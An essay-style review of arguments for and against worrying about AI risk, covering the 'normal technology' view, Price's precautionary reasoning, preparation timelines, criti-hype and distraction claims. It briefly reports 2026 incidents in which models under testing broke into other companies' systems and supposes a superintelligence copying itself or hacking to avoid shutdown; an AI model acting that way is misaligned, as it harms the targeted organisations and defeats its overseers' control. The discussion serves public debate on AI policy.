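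The break-ins of 2026 are mixed evidence for this view. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented some of them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But they had also argued that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that by then it should have proved reliable on less important tasks. The models involved in the break-ins entered other companies' systems while their developers were still testing them.

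Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analysed a similar argument, that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, by refusing to build it, keeping it away from weapons or switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances would be much use against a superintelligence, which could copy itself or hack into whatever it needed. Refusing to build it is more promising, but companies would have to recognise the danger beforehand and cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

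This reply assumes an AI that can outwit people, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI will be much more capable than people assisted by AI. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions could test their view, and if both turn out wrong, their case for ordinary controls becomes considerably weaker. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* already disputes that case, rejecting the idea that control is sufficient without alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend).

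### Harm from AI at its present level

AI can cause some serious harms without further progress. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists fake pornography made without people's consent, phishing scams, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks in October. He adds that effects on employment have been more modest than some people expected.

AI can make harms such as scams more common just by being cheap, as the security researcher Carlini argues in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*. Suppose a criminal needs 15 minutes to research a victim and write a convincing email, which costs $5 in labour. If one email in 1,000 brings in $2,000, the average return is $2 per email and the scam loses money. If AI writes an equally good email for five cents, the criminal makes an average of $1.95 on each one and has a reason to send millions.

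AI can also be dangerous because it is unreliable. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) says the problem with current systems is that they are too unreliable to trust, not too smart, and that people are rapidly giving them more power. He thinks human extinction is unlikely but fears catastrophes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, such systems until they are trustworthy.

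Better reliability doesn't necessarily reduce the number of accidents. Imagine a company whose AI agent takes 1,000 unsupervised actions a month and gets one in 100 badly wrong, so it makes ten serious errors a month. A year later it gets only one in 500 badly wrong, so the company trusts it with 20,000 actions a month, and it makes 40 serious errors.

Marcus is less convincing when he separates unreliability from intelligence. A much weaker model would also have been unreliable, but it couldn't have broken into well-defended companies, so the danger came from skill and poor control together. He recommends returning to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, but such software can cause trouble too. Automated trading probably played a part in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010.

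Worrying about AI doesn't require a belief in superintelligence. Newport rejects the idea in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, but he is still worried about AI.

### Small chances of very great harm

Even if the gravest dangers require much more capable AI, and such AI will probably not arrive soon, a small chance of disaster may still deserve attention. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

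One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the rubber seals in its boosters, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers estimated the actual risk at about one in 100.

Price suggests the safety record of airlines, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could kill everyone. Even that chance of extinction is equivalent to an average of 800 deaths in a world of eight billion people. He concludes that people who dismiss the risk have a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it, because they would have to be almost certain that they are right.

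Critics object that the principle would forbid nearly everything, since someone can always imagine a disaster. Price replies that many AI scientists' estimates are far from tiny. Critics also object that nobody can calculate these probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there are no similar past events to count and no precise model, and that forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Price accepts that the numbers are rough but says that decision makers have no alternative to using them, because doing nothing is also a choice.

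Even if Price is right, it doesn't follow that any particular precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p*₀ to *p*₁. On average it pays for itself only if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

Price's argument concerns *p*₀, the risk if we do nothing. A sceptic can agree that *p*₀ is too high and still doubt that the precaution would lower the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to restrictions on who may build powerful AI. They think such restrictions could make catastrophe more likely by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies' models.

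They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The example supports doing research, which they favor, but it doesn't justify putting the risk aside, since astronomers did not ignore the 2%. AI may also be harder to study safely, because someone may have to build a more capable AI to find out how it behaves, while observing an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous.

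### How long preparation takes

A danger that is years away can still require work now. If adequate safeguards take ten years to develop, and experts who expected a dangerous system in five years now expect it in twelve, work on the safeguards would have to start within two years to be finished in time.

| Work on safeguards begins | Safeguards are ready | If the system arrives in year 5 | If it arrives in year 12 |
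| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | Year 10 | 5 years late | 2 years early |
| In 2 years | Year 12 | 7 years late | Just in time |
| In 5 years | Year 15 | 10 years late | 3 years late |

The new forecast is very good news, but it does not justify putting off the work for more than two years. It may even strengthen the case for starting, because the safeguards can now be ready in time. Under the old forecast they would have come too late, and the only hope would have been to delay the system or settle for worse safeguards that could be built faster.

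Uncertainty makes waiting riskier. Say there is a 25% chance that the system arrives in year 8, a 50% chance of year 12 and a 25% chance of year 16, so that the average is still 12. If work starts now, the safeguards are ready in year 10, and there is a 25% chance that they come too late. If it starts in three years, they are ready in year 13, and the chance that they come too late rises to 75%.

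Ten years is an invented figure, but institutions do move slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

El Louadi objects that nobody can design controls for a machine that doesn't exist. That is probably true of some technical work. Suppose six of the ten years of work can begin only when early versions of the dangerous system appear, three years before the system itself. Starting now would then be less useful, but the safeguards would be three years late however slowly AI advances, so the objection gives little reason to worry less. Other preparations, such as hiring experts into government or protecting whistleblowers, don't depend on the details of the machine.

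### False alarms and costly early rules

The sceptic's best reply is that precautions can also do harm. Rules written early may fit the technology badly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of classing all of insurance as "high-risk", although an insurer might use AI to decide claims or merely to read scanned forms. They also warn that strict limits on powerful models would reduce competition, so a weakness in one widely used model would affect everyone who depended on it, as when computer worms attacked Microsoft Windows. False alarms also do harm, because people who have heard several wrong predictions of disaster may ignore a correct one.

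How many false alarms we should tolerate depends on how much harm each one does. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Testing AI models and reporting incidents seem more like the emergency room, since a false alarm wastes some money and time. A ban on publishing models is closer to the courtroom. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on people's freedom that rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject.

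The expected speed of progress should matter much more for some policies than for others. Early warning systems, incident reports and defences against hacking are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Licences and bans are much easier to justify if a dangerous system is close, so someone who becomes convinced that one is decades away has a good reason to oppose them for now.

### Do warnings advertise AI?

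In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product and turns them into warnings. For example, a critic who warns that AI will soon outwit humanity accepts the seller's claims about how powerful it is. Vinsel prefers to look at what people do with AI, and his *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) describes them adopting it in "the most normal way imaginable". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) similarly argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that protesters reinforce corporate hype when they treat "AI" as a single agent.

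Marcus (2026) goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* and says that a decade of such warnings has made AI companies richer and more powerful. He writes that investors put in billions more whenever people warn that AI will kill us all.

To support this, Marcus would need to show that companies raised more money than they would have without the warnings, not just that warnings and investment rose together. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed people. Marcus's own figures for November 2026 also fit poorly with his claim, because they show AI companies losing value two months after the most widely reported warnings in years. He attributes the losses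 partly to the election and changes at Nvidia.

Warnings would also be a risky form of advertising, because they make regulation more likely. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

Whether the people giving the warnings are sincere is a separate question. Marcus thinks at least some people at these companies believe what they say. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall criticises some left-leaning critics for reflexively dismissing the warnings as scare tactics, although he shares much of their distrust. Even a cynical warning that brought in money could be accurate. If criti-hype is common, that is a reason to check claims about AI's abilities more carefully, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

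### Do warnings distract from present harms?

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the debate about AI. He says this happens at least once a year.

Swoboda and colleagues make the distraction argument easier to test by dividing it into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who favour self-regulation, corporate messages about future risks, and legislation about future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

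Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument that warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, held steady or grew while warnings about extinction spread. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that there could be some trade-offs.

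Their evidence is a little dated, since Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks in 2025, and one of the lead authors works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. But later evidence mostly supports them. Hoes and Gilardi's readers did not become less concerned about present harms, and House Democrats wrote about both job losses and the break-ins in one letter.

To show distraction, critics would need evidence that officials or funders did less about present harms than they otherwise would have. A researcher could look for this by counting hearings, investigations and grants concerned with bias or fraud before and after each of Sinha's annual surges of attention.

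Even then, the attention would not necessarily be misplaced. If the risk of catastrophe is substantial, it deserves some attention. The distraction argument therefore assumes that the risk is low, and can't also be evidence for that assumption.

### What a responsible sceptic can conclude

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) accepts that AI is progressing rapidly. He does not call today's AI fancy autocomplete or predict that its progress will soon stall. But he is sceptical of what he describes as the "superintelligence perspective", which holds that within the next few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams doubts all three predictions, partly because such extraordinary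 events are rare and predicting them requires extraordinary evidence.

He sees two limits to his own position. First, he knows of no decisive argument for doubt, so sceptics must accept that the other side may be right, and that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Second, the best arguments for doubt are about speed and scale. They suggest that change will be slower and less dramatic than enthusiasts expect, but they don't show that it will take a different direction.

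Past forecasts give sceptics reason to be humble. Williams notes that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Marcus fairly asked whether the methods behind later mathematical results work in fields where software can't check the answers. Sceptics can reasonably wait for evidence on that, but they can't assume the methods will fail there.

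If good evidence showed that progress had slowed, it would be reasonable to worry less about catastrophe from superhuman AI in the next few years and to be more patient about drastic rules, but not to worry less about scams, surveillance or unreliable agents. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare, but it wouldn't show that a capable AI would have harmful goals.

Rising worry is also not evidence of rising danger. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* suggests that people dislike new technologies partly because they overvalue what they already have and avoid uncertainty. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) recalls that the Archbishop of York told the English in 1014 that the world was "nearing the end". The English had good reason to fear the Viking armies, but the world did not end.

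Steady public worry is no better a guide to the risk. The level of concern Pew measured was the same in 2026 as in 2023, although AI had become much more capable and had begun breaking into companies. Specialists' fears deserve more weight when they come with evidence that others can examine, such as an account of what a model did in a test.
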